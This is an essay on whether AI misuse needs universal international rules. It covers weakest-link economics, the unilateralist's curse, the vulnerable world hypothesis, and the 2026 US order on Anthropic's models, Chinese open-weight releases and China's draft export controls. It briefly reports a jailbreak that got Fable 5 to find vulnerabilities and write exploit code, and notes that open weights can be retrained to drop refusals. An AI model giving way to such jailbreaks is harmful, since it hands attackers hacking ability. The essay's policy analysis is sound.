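# Weakest-link jurisdictions and universal coverage against AI misuse

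## The argument that one permissive state can defeat everyone else's rules

In AI governance, misuse means people deliberately using an AI system to cause serious harm, with the system doing what they ask. Any country can pass laws against models that make such harm easy. But a developer in a permissive jurisdiction, a state or territory whose law or enforcement allows what others forbid, could defeat those laws by training or publishing a dangerous model that malicious people everywhere could then use. This is a weakest-link problem, in which the least careful participant sets the level of protection for everyone. Some advocates of international AI rules conclude that only binding rules on nearly every state could prevent misuse.

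A mild example is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for anyone to download in January 2025. By the end of the month, Italy's data-protection authority had ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and the company's chatbot app was gone from Italian app stores. But the model stayed on Hugging Face, an American website for sharing models, so people in Italy could still download a smaller version and run it on a good laptop without sending DeepSeek any data. Running the model locally addressed the Italian complaint, which was about privacy. If the complaint had been about what the model could help a person do, the order would have achieved almost nothing.

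### Weights, training and release

The file that the person in Milan downloads contains the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set these numbers by training the model on enormous amounts of text and other data, using an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the model's predictions. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, but it happens once, in one place. People anywhere can then copy the finished model in the time a download takes and run it on far less hardware.

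Under closed access, the developer keeps the model's weights (its trained parameters) on its own servers and lets people use the model through an app or a programming interface. It can log requests, refuse them, close accounts and fix safeguards that fail. The developer loses these controls when it releases the weights openly. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the model, run it and alter it, including by retraining it to drop its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Closed access does not solve the cross-border problem, since a company in a permissive jurisdiction could sell a closed service to customers abroad with little vetting, although some government can still order that company to stop.

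Misuse does not require a failure of alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue something else, but a system that does what its user intends can also be dangerous. A chemistry assistant that follows instructions faithfully will follow a poisoner's instructions too. Better obedience therefore does not solve the problem, and may make it a little worse, because reliable tools are also more useful to criminals. A properly aligned model might refuse to help the poisoner, but someone with the weights could train it to stop refusing.

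### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some AI models, existing or on the way, enable people to do grave harm that they could not otherwise do.
2. People in every state can use a model that a developer has trained or released in one state.
3. The laws of the other states do not reach the state where this happens.
4. Unless a binding rule restrains it, some state able to host such a model will permit it.
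5. Preventing the misuse therefore requires binding rules on nearly every state.

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, come close to making the whole argument. They argue that people can reach AI products across borders, that the effects of misuse and accidents also cross borders, and that national regulation "may be ineffective for managing the risks of AI even within states". Their conclusion is more cautious than step 5. They sketch an international body that would set safety standards, help states apply them, and might later monitor compliance.

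For the first premise, Ho and colleagues cite systems that had already reinvented dangerous chemicals and solved basic problems in synthetic biology, and the prospect of AI-written malware that keeps changing its form. These examples are better evidence that the risk is growing than of how large it is. How far the premise holds depends on how much a model adds to what a determined person could do without it. It also depends on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it, because a long lag gives defenders time to prepare.

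The second premise is hard to dispute for open-weight models, and the American and Chinese open-weight releases of 2026 are the most direct evidence on it. It is weaker for closed services, because their operators can turn away foreign customers if they have a reason to.

The third premise understates what the law can do. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, models the contest between regulators and technology companies as a three-step game. First, a government regulates conduct on its own territory. Companies then comply, leave the market, or evade the rules by moving the activity to a laxer country while still supplying the original customers. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or extends its law beyond its borders. Evasion is easy for a supplier of digital goods but hard for a carmaker, whose goods customs officers can seize at the port. For example, Google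 scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where fair use protected it, and so avoided European copyright liability for the scanning, although Europeans could use the result. An AI company can similarly train a model in a laxer country and supply it to customers elsewhere.

Yet Lancieri and colleagues also observe that such evasion is fairly rare, partly because firms know how governments can respond. American and European competition authorities prosecute cartels formed abroad if they raise prices at home. Since 2018, the US CLOUD Act has required US-based companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it. These powers work against firms with customers, staff or assets in the regulating state. They are much less effective against a laboratory that gives its weights away and sells nothing abroad, and less effective still against a foreign government's own laboratory.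 The third premise is therefore true of some developers but false of others, mostly those with business to lose. The American and Chinese controls of 2026 are relevant to how far a state's reach extends in practice.

The fourth premise is the hardest to check because it is a prediction about governments. A state may be permissive by choice. Lancieri and colleagues describe how companies can encourage a host country to stay lax by sharing the gains of evasion with it. Their example is Ireland, which pitched itself to technology firms as a low-tax, low-regulation base inside the European Union and left other members to bear part of the harm. A state may also be permissive because it has a decent law but nobody to enforce it. In either case, the state matters to this premise only if it has the chips, power and skills to host training of a model at the danger level in question. A lax state without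 chips can host a copy of such a model, but only after someone has trained it elsewhere and released or leaked it. The location of the world's computing power is therefore the main evidence on this premise.

Step 5 does not quite follow from the premises. They support a need for universal coverage, the condition in which every capable jurisdiction has accepted a rule and enforces it, rather than agreement by "nearly every state." Universal coverage could require five states or fifty, and a treaty with 190 signatures could still fall short of it. The premises also do not show that a treaty is the only way to get a holdout to comply, where a holdout is a state that stays outside an agreed rule, or joins and does not enforce it. Governments have pressed holdouts over money laundering, unsafe ships and tax havens, and those three efforts are the best available evidence on whether pressure from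 a club of states can replace general consent.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The vocabulary comes from the economics of public goods. A public good benefits everyone, including those who paid nothing toward it, and one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for the next. Economists had usually assumed that the amount available is simply the total of what people contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. Let x₁, x₂, … xₙ be the contributions of n parties and X the amount that all of them enjoy:

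- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, … xₙ)
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, … xₙ)

The economist Scott Barrett applied the scheme to relations between states in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) and in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cutting greenhouse gases is a sum, because a tonne counts the same whichever country cuts it. Developing a polio vaccine is a best shot, because American researchers did it and the whole world uses the result. Eradicating polio is a weakest link, because it fails if the disease remains in even one country. Barrett also counts defence against bioterrorism as a weakest link, which makes it similar to preventing AI misuse.

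Hirshleifer showed that parties acting voluntarily undersupply a weakest-link good less than a good that depends on the sum of contributions, and undersupply a best-shot good most. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a later note correcting a diagram, shows why. If country A wants at most 4 units of protection, given what they cost it, and country B wants at most 7, A supplies 4 however much B does. B also stops at 4, because any excess would protect nobody. The less willing country determines the outcome, but neither can free-ride, because supplying less than 4 would immediately lower its own protection. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed these predictions in experiments where participants moved in sequence.

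It is doubtful how much of this reassurance applies to AI, because the model assumes that every party wants the good and is harmed by its own failure to provide it. A state that welcomes a permissive laboratory keeps the jobs, tax revenue and prestige but shares the harm with the rest of the world. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods describes the same imbalance in bioterrorism, where each country gets only a fraction of the global benefit of prevention and cannot count on the others to stop an attack. Countries therefore tend to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines.

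The last country with smallpox had a stronger incentive to eliminate it than the last capable state has to hold back dangerous AI models. Smallpox is the only human disease that a global campaign has eradicated. The campaign cost about $100 million beyond ordinary disease control, spread over roughly ten years, and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year afterwards. It still nearly failed, even though the incentive grew toward the end. The last country with smallpox stood to gain a great deal by eliminating it, because every country could then stop vaccinating. The last capable state to hold back dangerous models gets no such benefit, has to keep holding back year after year, and would be the world's only supplier if it changed its mind.

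AI misuse also fits the weakest-link formula imperfectly in another respect. Hirshleifer notes cases between the sum and the weakest link, which can be described by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. If every weight is 1, the result is a plain sum, and if the smallest contribution has weight 1 and the others 0, it is a pure weakest link. AI misuse probably belongs somewhere in between. One open release of a dangerous model causes most of the damage, but a second release of a better model from another country adds to it, so restraint by the second country still has some value. Part of the protection against misuse is also a best shot, because if one laboratory finds and publishes a vaccine or the repair for a software flaw, everyone can use it, whatever the permissive state does.

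Governments may also disagree about whether they want the good at all. In *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) accepts the three-way scheme but objects to stretching it. Barrett suggests that a worldwide ban on reproductive cloning could count as a global public good, and extends the idea to therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement. Anomaly replies that the framework is attractive because it deals with outcomes that everyone can recognise as beneficial whatever their moral commitments, and that bans on those technologies do not meet that test. Most governments presumably do not want a cheap recipe for a pathogen in circulation. They would agree much less about banning a general-purpose model that could supply the recipe but also has many harmless uses, and a country that sees open models as its only route to advanced AI may regard the ban itself as the harm.

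### The unilateralist's curse

Such a country might release a model with good intentions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* why good intentions do not remove the problem. In one example, each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen judge it a bad idea, but one judges that the benefits exceed the costs and cools the planet on its own.

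Their model has N agents who all want the common good. The initiative has a true value V\*, which nobody knows. Each agent sees V\* plus a random error and goes ahead if the total looks positive. When V\* is negative, let p be the probability that a given agent mistakenly sees a positive value. The probability that at least one of them acts is then

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

which climbs toward 1 as N grows. If V\* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each agent errs about 16% of the time, and with only four agents the chance that somebody acts is already about one half. No agent is biased. The trouble is that the most optimistic estimate decides the matter, and the most optimistic of many estimates is usually too high.

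Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which someone in this position should hold back from acting alone, for example by deferring to a vote or to existing law. But they add that deferring to national law only moves the curse to the level of nations, where the most optimistic nation is the most likely to permit the action. This supports the fourth premise without assuming bad faith. They also show that the curse works in reverse when any one party can block an initiative, as when a treaty takes effect only if every signatory ratifies it. A near-universal AI rule would face both problems, because the state most optimistic about AI can defeat the restraint and the one most pessimistic about the treaty can keep it from taking effect.

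The main objection is historical, and Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War, most people with access to them would probably have voted against it. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that the successes may simply be more memorable than the failures, and that the curse could have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority. The first answer is a fair guess. More basically, a lone release does harm only if V\* is negative. If V\* is positive, the same arithmetic helps, because somebody will go ahead even when one or two others are too cautious. The curse gives a reason to expect that some state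 will release a model that nobody should release, but it cannot show whether a given model should be released, which is what people disagree about for most open-weight models.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The most sweeping case for universal restraint comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 article *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, in which he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white and some grey. None has been black, which would mean a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, no amount of caution at one university or in one country would have kept the secret for long, and a few people somewhere would have used it.

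The hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone abhors, states have no reliable way to solve high-stakes coordination problems among themselves, and human motives vary so widely that some people would destroy on a vast scale even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. For the "easy nukes" kind of vulnerability, Bostrom says, one actor's decision to be more careful would do basically nothing. He suggests that even halving the number of dangerous people might cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because very few people could cause devastation with a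 sufficiently destructive technology.

That seems to be the purest form of the argument from the permissive state, but it requires more than a rule among states. Bostrom identifies two gaps, one in governance between states and one in policing within them, and a general remedy has to fill both. If dangerous model weights are already on thousands of private computers, an agreement between governments comes too late and only policing is left. He pictures thorough policing as everyone wearing a camera and microphone around their neck, with software monitoring the feed. He calculates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

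Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, only that confidence in its falsehood would be unreasonable, and he says almost nothing about the drawbacks of the remedy because he considers them well known. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is steadily making the world more vulnerable in this way and points out the downsides of relying too heavily on governance. The second worry matters more here. An authority able to compel every state on earth would itself be a single point of failure, and nobody could move out of its jurisdiction. Fraud, harassment and most hacking also fall far below the threshold of 15% of humanity, so the hypothesis supports universal rules only for the few misuses that could plausibly come near it. Even for some of those, Bostrom mentions narrower protections, such as having a small number of closely monitored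 firms supply synthetic DNA as a service. DNA synthesis would then be a chokepoint, meaning a good or service that an activity requires and few parties control, and a would-be poisoner with an obedient model would still have to get past it.

### Counting the capable states

The formula for the curse also shows roughly how much the number of states matters. Suppose each capable jurisdiction refrains from permitting a dangerous release with probability 0.98 in any year, independently of the others. The probability that all N refrain is 0.98ᴺ for one year and 0.98¹⁰ᴺ for ten.

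| Capable states | All refrain for one year | All refrain for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| 190 | 0.02 | practically 0 |

The figure of 0.98 is invented, but the pattern does not depend on it. The middle row can be used to compare two hypothetical treaties. The first collects 180 signatures, none from the ten capable states, so the probability for the year stays at 0.82. Only the ten capable states sign the second, which raises each one's reliability to 0.998 and the probability for the year to 0.98. One can therefore learn very little from a count of signatures without knowing how many states could host the training, and that number changes. Ho and colleagues cite estimates from before 2023 that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost $1 million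 four years later, and many more states could afford it.

The same arithmetic also weakens the argument. If the second treaty loses one signatory, nine states stand at 0.998 and the tenth remains at 0.98, so the probability that all refrain is still 0.96. The yearly risk falls from 18% to about 4%, and the last signature would lower it only to about 2%. The tenth state matters much more if it is set on being permissive. If its probability of refraining is 0.5, the probability that all ten refrain is 0.49, and if its probability is zero, so is the total. Displacement, the movement of a restricted activity to a place where it is not restricted, makes this more likely, because laboratories that nine states turn away have good reason to court the tenth. Whether coverage must be universal or merely wide therefore depends on whether the remaining states are careless or willing to host what the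 others restrict.

The most doubtful assumption is that states act independently. Governments copy one another, read the same risk assessments and answer to the same allies. If each of ten states refrains with probability 0.98, the chance that all ten refrain can be as high as 0.98, when they always lapse together, and as low as 0.80, when no two ever lapse in the same year. Independence gives 0.82, close to the bottom of that range, so linked behaviour would mostly raise the chance that all ten refrain. With 190 states the range runs from 0 to 0.98, which is too wide to tell us almost anything. These ranges also assume that each state's probability of refraining stays at 0.98. That probability falls when governments expect somebody else to release a dangerous model next year, because they then have less reason to hold their own developers back this year.

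### A weak link and a race to the bottom

That last possibility belongs to a different problem, the race to the bottom, which people often confuse with this one. In such a race, states loosen their rules to compete, each because the others are doing so or might. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes a race of this kind in AI. He uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead of its rivals. One of his examples is a ten-year freeze on AI regulation by US states, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 but Congress did not enact. Abiri thinks giving up oversight fails even on its own terms, because the resulting lead does not last. By the figures he cites, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

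A weakest-link problem can arise without any competition between states to loosen their rules. Even if every other state keeps its rules as strict as before, one lax state with enough chips still exposes them all. Competition and weak links can reinforce each other, as in Europe, where Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched some of Ireland's inducements to technology companies, but they call for different agreements. The leading competitors can end a race among themselves and ignore the stragglers, because the pressure to loosen came from the leaders. In a weakest-link problem, the danger comes from the stragglers, or at least the capable ones. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could stop the two from undercutting each other and still leave everyone exposed to a third state with enough chips to train the model.

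## American and Chinese controls and the open-weight releases of 2026

In June 2026 the United States restricted two AI models without waiting for China or any other country to do the same. The American company Anthropic had released both on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had heavy safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, offered only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Within days, a Chinese company published a strong open-weight model that no American order could withdraw. These events can be read as a foreign release defeating a national rule. Another reading became plausible in October, when China, the supposed holdout, drafted its own export controls without any treaty.

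### The order of 12 June

On the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the order covered foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

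According to Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model, as opposed to the chips that train it. They add that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, so a ban on foreign nationals bars many engineers from using their own company's product. The government did not publish the directive, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* relied on Anthropic's description to discuss its legal basis.

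A jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, triggered the order. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the demonstration code. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result. If it is correct, the order was futile in this respect even before any new releases, because a Chinese model already offered foreigners what the order kept from them.

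The government presumably feared more than the Amazon report described. A better jailbreak of Fable 5 might have given users the hacking ability of Mythos 5, which by Anthropic's account exceeded that of any other model and of all but the most skilled human experts. No foreign developer had published anything comparable.

The order ended through negotiation. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests than before. On 26 June the Commerce Department let the company restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), but did not mention any change for Fable 5 in its letter. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable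 5* (2026) put the interruption at 18 days.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to security commitments by Anthropic. These included giving government testers earlier access to new models and telling officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. Foreign competition may have added to the pressure on Washington, but the commitments cited concern safeguards.

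### GLM-5.2, the day after and the week after

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, announced its model GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order. In *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, Willison (2026) dates the launch for subscribers to Z.ai's coding service to 13 June and the release of the weights to 16 June. SemiAnalysis also says the files appeared on Hugging Face on 16 June, though many accounts date the open-weight release to 13 June. The weights came under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and resell the work.

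Graylin and Rosenwasser call the GLM-5.2 release "the market's reply" and say its timing was no coincidence. They say the same of two other announcements that month. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free of the risk of export controls. The newsletter TensorFeed called the order and the GLM-5.2 release "not strictly connected", but added that people would connect them anyway and were right to.

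The caution is justified for the model itself, which the order cannot have prompted. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and succeeds two models of similar size. A model that large takes a long time to train, so Z.ai must have had it nearly ready before anyone outside the government knew about the order. But the order probably influenced when and how Z.ai announced the model. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026), written on 14 June, found no benchmark results, technical details or weights, and the official blog page would not load. It looks as if Z.ai brought the announcement forward to make it while the order was in the news. When the weights did come out, the accompanying description promised "no regional limits, technical access without borders".

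Whether the release made the order pointless depends on what GLM-5.2 could do. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that within a week it led the rankings of openly available models, which leave out Fable 5. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* treats it as the first open model to reach the standard of Claude Opus 4.5 in practical programming. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, which would put GLM-5.2 nearly seven months behind. Z.ai's founder told Elon Musk that open-weight models with Fable's capabilities would arrive "sooner than Q1 2027".

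A programmer in Lagos who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could download a decent substitute, GLM-5.2, four days later, but a criminal who wanted the hacking ability of Mythos 5 could not download an equivalent. The order failed to keep good AI from foreigners, though that may not have been its aim. Because GLM-5.2 lacked Mythos 5's hacking ability, its release is very little evidence about whether the order could have kept a dangerous capability from them.

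Most of the evidence Graylin and Rosenwasser offer concerns ordinary customers, such as programmers, switching to Chinese models. They report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have built national models on Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser think foreign governments and companies learned from the order that American AI can become unavailable overnight. This shift affects misuse indirectly, because a company that loses foreign customers can no longer see what they are doing, and the open models they switch to have no operator who could close an abuser's account.

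### Kimi K3 and the argument in Washington

Moonshot AI came closer to the American leaders a month later. On 16 July it launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. AKE Group's *China* (2026) reports that independent evaluators ranked K3 third among all model families on several composite benchmarks, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. K3 came first on one leaderboard for building the visible parts of websites, where developers compare results without knowing which model produced them. It scored 1,679 points there, just above Fable 5, according to Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*.

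If the June order had still been in force, K3's weights would have appeared on the order's 45th day. K3 supports the first reading much better than GLM-5.2 does. An American restriction that lasted only a few months would have had little effect on foreigners' access to general ability.

Misuse, however, depends on particular abilities. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) cites a joint American and British government analysis that rated recent leading Chinese models well behind in offensive cyber capabilities, even though K3 was close to the top in general rankings. Webster also notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Anyone may download K3, but few amateurs can run it at home. A hostile government or a well-funded criminal group could run it, and other users can rent access from companies that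 host open models.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised China still allowed an open release of a model as capable as K3. The release reopened a debate in Washington about whether open-weight models should face restrictions like those on advanced chips.

Some senior officials preferred to target how Chinese companies train their models. They said they would investigate these companies for distillation, which means using one model's outputs to help train another, and might impose sanctions for theft of intellectual property. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July that Washington was stigmatising Chinese companies on groundless pretexts (MOFCOM, 2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency jointly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial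 scale" and advised American companies on how to defend themselves. The ministry responded the next day (MOFCOM, 2026).

The accusation matters to the weakest-link argument whether or not distillation amounts to theft. If Chinese open-weight models get much of their ability from the outputs of closed American ones, American companies have some influence over what foreign laboratories can later release, because they could detect customers who collect answers in bulk and cut them off. That influence is slight if distillation is only a minor shortcut, as it may be for laboratories as strong as Moonshot, and it ends once the weights are public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls then work only at the right chokepoints.

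American technology companies opposed a ban. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that the country's leadership in AI will depend on a strong, open ecosystem that reaches every sector of the economy, which no single frontier model can provide. The letter also argues that models anyone can inspect, modify and run on their own machines give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. OpenAI signed days later, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. The signatories also asked the government not to confuse distillation, which every major laboratory uses, with unlawful misappropriation, and to address misappropriation through narrower laws and contracts.

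The letter makes a good case that a ban on American open weights would be costly. Such a ban would also do little about K3, since it would leave the Chinese weights available and remove their American competitors. This is the situation that the argument for universal coverage describes. Someone who accepts that a one-country ban is useless can conclude either that there should be no ban or that it should cover every capable state. Which is right depends on how dangerous the models are, and the letter does not settle that because it is about economic opportunity.

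Anthropic has emphasised testing and computing power. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed binding tests before release and a government power to block unsafe models, much as the American Food and Drug Administration can refuse a drug. After the order ended, the company asked for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes Anthropic's other argument, that the United States can safely slow its own development only if tighter controls on chips and computing slow China at the same time. A power to block releases would apply to American developers, open or closed, but not to Moonshot, which is presumably why Anthropic also argues for tighter controls.

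Critics argue that tighter controls would only speed up China's efforts to do without American technology. The best known is Jensen Huang, who led the chipmaker Nvidia until November. Graylin and Rosenwasser make a similar argument about the past three years, when the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed despite repeated restrictions. They favour domestic testing, however, and note that China already requires a security assessment before any public-facing AI service can launch, with more than 700 models registered by the end of 2025.

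American chip controls may have made open releases more attractive. Webster observes that Chinese start-ups have too few chips to both serve all their users and train their next models. Such a company loses less by publishing its weights, because others can then run the model on their own machines, and it gains attention, investment and recruits. The Jamestown Foundation sees Beijing's support for open weights partly as a hedge against American bans on computing exports. It is hard to say how much the controls encourage open releases, and the chip shortage also slows the training of more dangerous models.

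### China's draft export controls

Beijing was already showing signs of reconsidering in early July, before Kimi K3 came out. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be close, because models like GLM-5.2 were catching up with the frontier so quickly. At about the same time, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026).

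Nine days after the Reuters report, President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that the world should encourage open source and openness. He also called for security, controllability and better safeguards against loss of control. Because of those calls, Webster disagreed with the many who thought the speech had settled whether Beijing would stop open releases. He concluded in August that Beijing could stop them but had not decided whether to do so.

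By then Chinese officials were consulting companies about limiting foreign downloads of model weights (OODA Loop, *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*). Foreign customers would still have been able to use the models as a service. Part of the aim was to stop Western buyers from acquiring advanced Chinese technology and promising start-ups. People in the industry reportedly warned regulators about the effects of tighter controls (TechRepublic, *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*).

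MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology announced the draft on 16 October in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). It would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI and cover large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing. The rest concern medicine and solar power. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the export of the other 26.

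China bans the export of prohibited technologies, including AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists as prohibited the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. Exporters need a licence for restricted technologies, including AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) points to the leading general-purpose models as another target for restriction.

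How a company supplies its model abroad matters as much as what the model is. Most of the detail comes from the ministry's spokesperson, in an interview reported by Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*:

| What a Chinese company does with restricted AI technology | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells foreigners access through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
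| Installs a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Deploys a restricted model locally abroad | Licence required |
| Deploys it in the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Publishes the technology as open source | Automatic licence, with approval almost at once |
| Transfers technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

The exemption for online access makes sense if the concern is misuse, since the company keeps control of the model. AsiaOne's report on the draft, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), featured the exemption prominently. The treatment of open source makes much less sense as a guard against misuse, because publishing the weights gives up more control than any other item in the table, yet it gets nearly the easiest approval.

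A separate registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with the ministry before it exports any listed technology, stating the recipient, destination, purpose and expected price. The announcement does not require the company to wait for the ministry's consent before exporting. The requirement covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, and foreign takeovers of the technology's owner. The announcement does not mention open-weight releases, although an open licence is arguably a licence for use abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, have registered. Z.ai has released the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

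Public consultation ended on 15 November. No final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December, so the registration duty remains in force while the prohibitions and licences are still proposals.

### A gate that stands open

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* reads the draft as signalling a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open-weight models. A column in Singapore's Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argues that Beijing is not cutting off open releases now but is making clear that it can. The column fits the text of the draft better, because the licences would be automatic. CNAS may still prove right about the direction. Even an automatic licence requires a filing, so officials would know about a release before it happened, and they could stop it simply by no longer granting the licence automatically.

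This counts against the prediction that some capable state will always permit a dangerous release unless a binding international rule restrains it. China had the most to gain from being permissive, yet its government wrote the beginnings of a restraint with no treaty expected. In its published answers to reporters, ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry included misuse among its reasons, warning that non-state actors or malicious groups could obtain such technology and harm both China's security and that of humanity. Officials have a selfish reason to mean it, because malicious code generated with a Chinese model works just as well against a power station in Chengdu as against one abroad.

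The ministry also justified its controls by pointing out that every major economy has some. This is slight evidence that governments' decisions are not independent. The American order in June may have made the Chinese draft easier to defend, though the ministry did not mention the order and had already revised its catalogue several times since 2001.

A government that restricts AI out of self-interest will do so only as far as that interest requires. In Hirshleifer's example of two countries sharing a weakest-link good, protection settles at the level that the less willing country wants for itself. China's government might therefore tolerate an open model that mainly endangers people elsewhere. Webster thinks a growing cyber threat to Chinese interests could lead Beijing to impose controls. He doubts that fear of dissidents would, since anyone using an open model to organise against the Communist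 Party would still have to get online through layers of identity checks and surveillance.

The draft's criteria also correspond poorly to how dangerous a technology is. The ministry promised to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced. That makes sense for protecting a commercial lead but not for preventing misuse, because a model that could help someone attack a water system could still do so after better models appear. The prohibited category lists technology for producing malicious code, but a general-purpose model good enough at programming could also produce it, and might qualify for an automatic licence as open-source technology.

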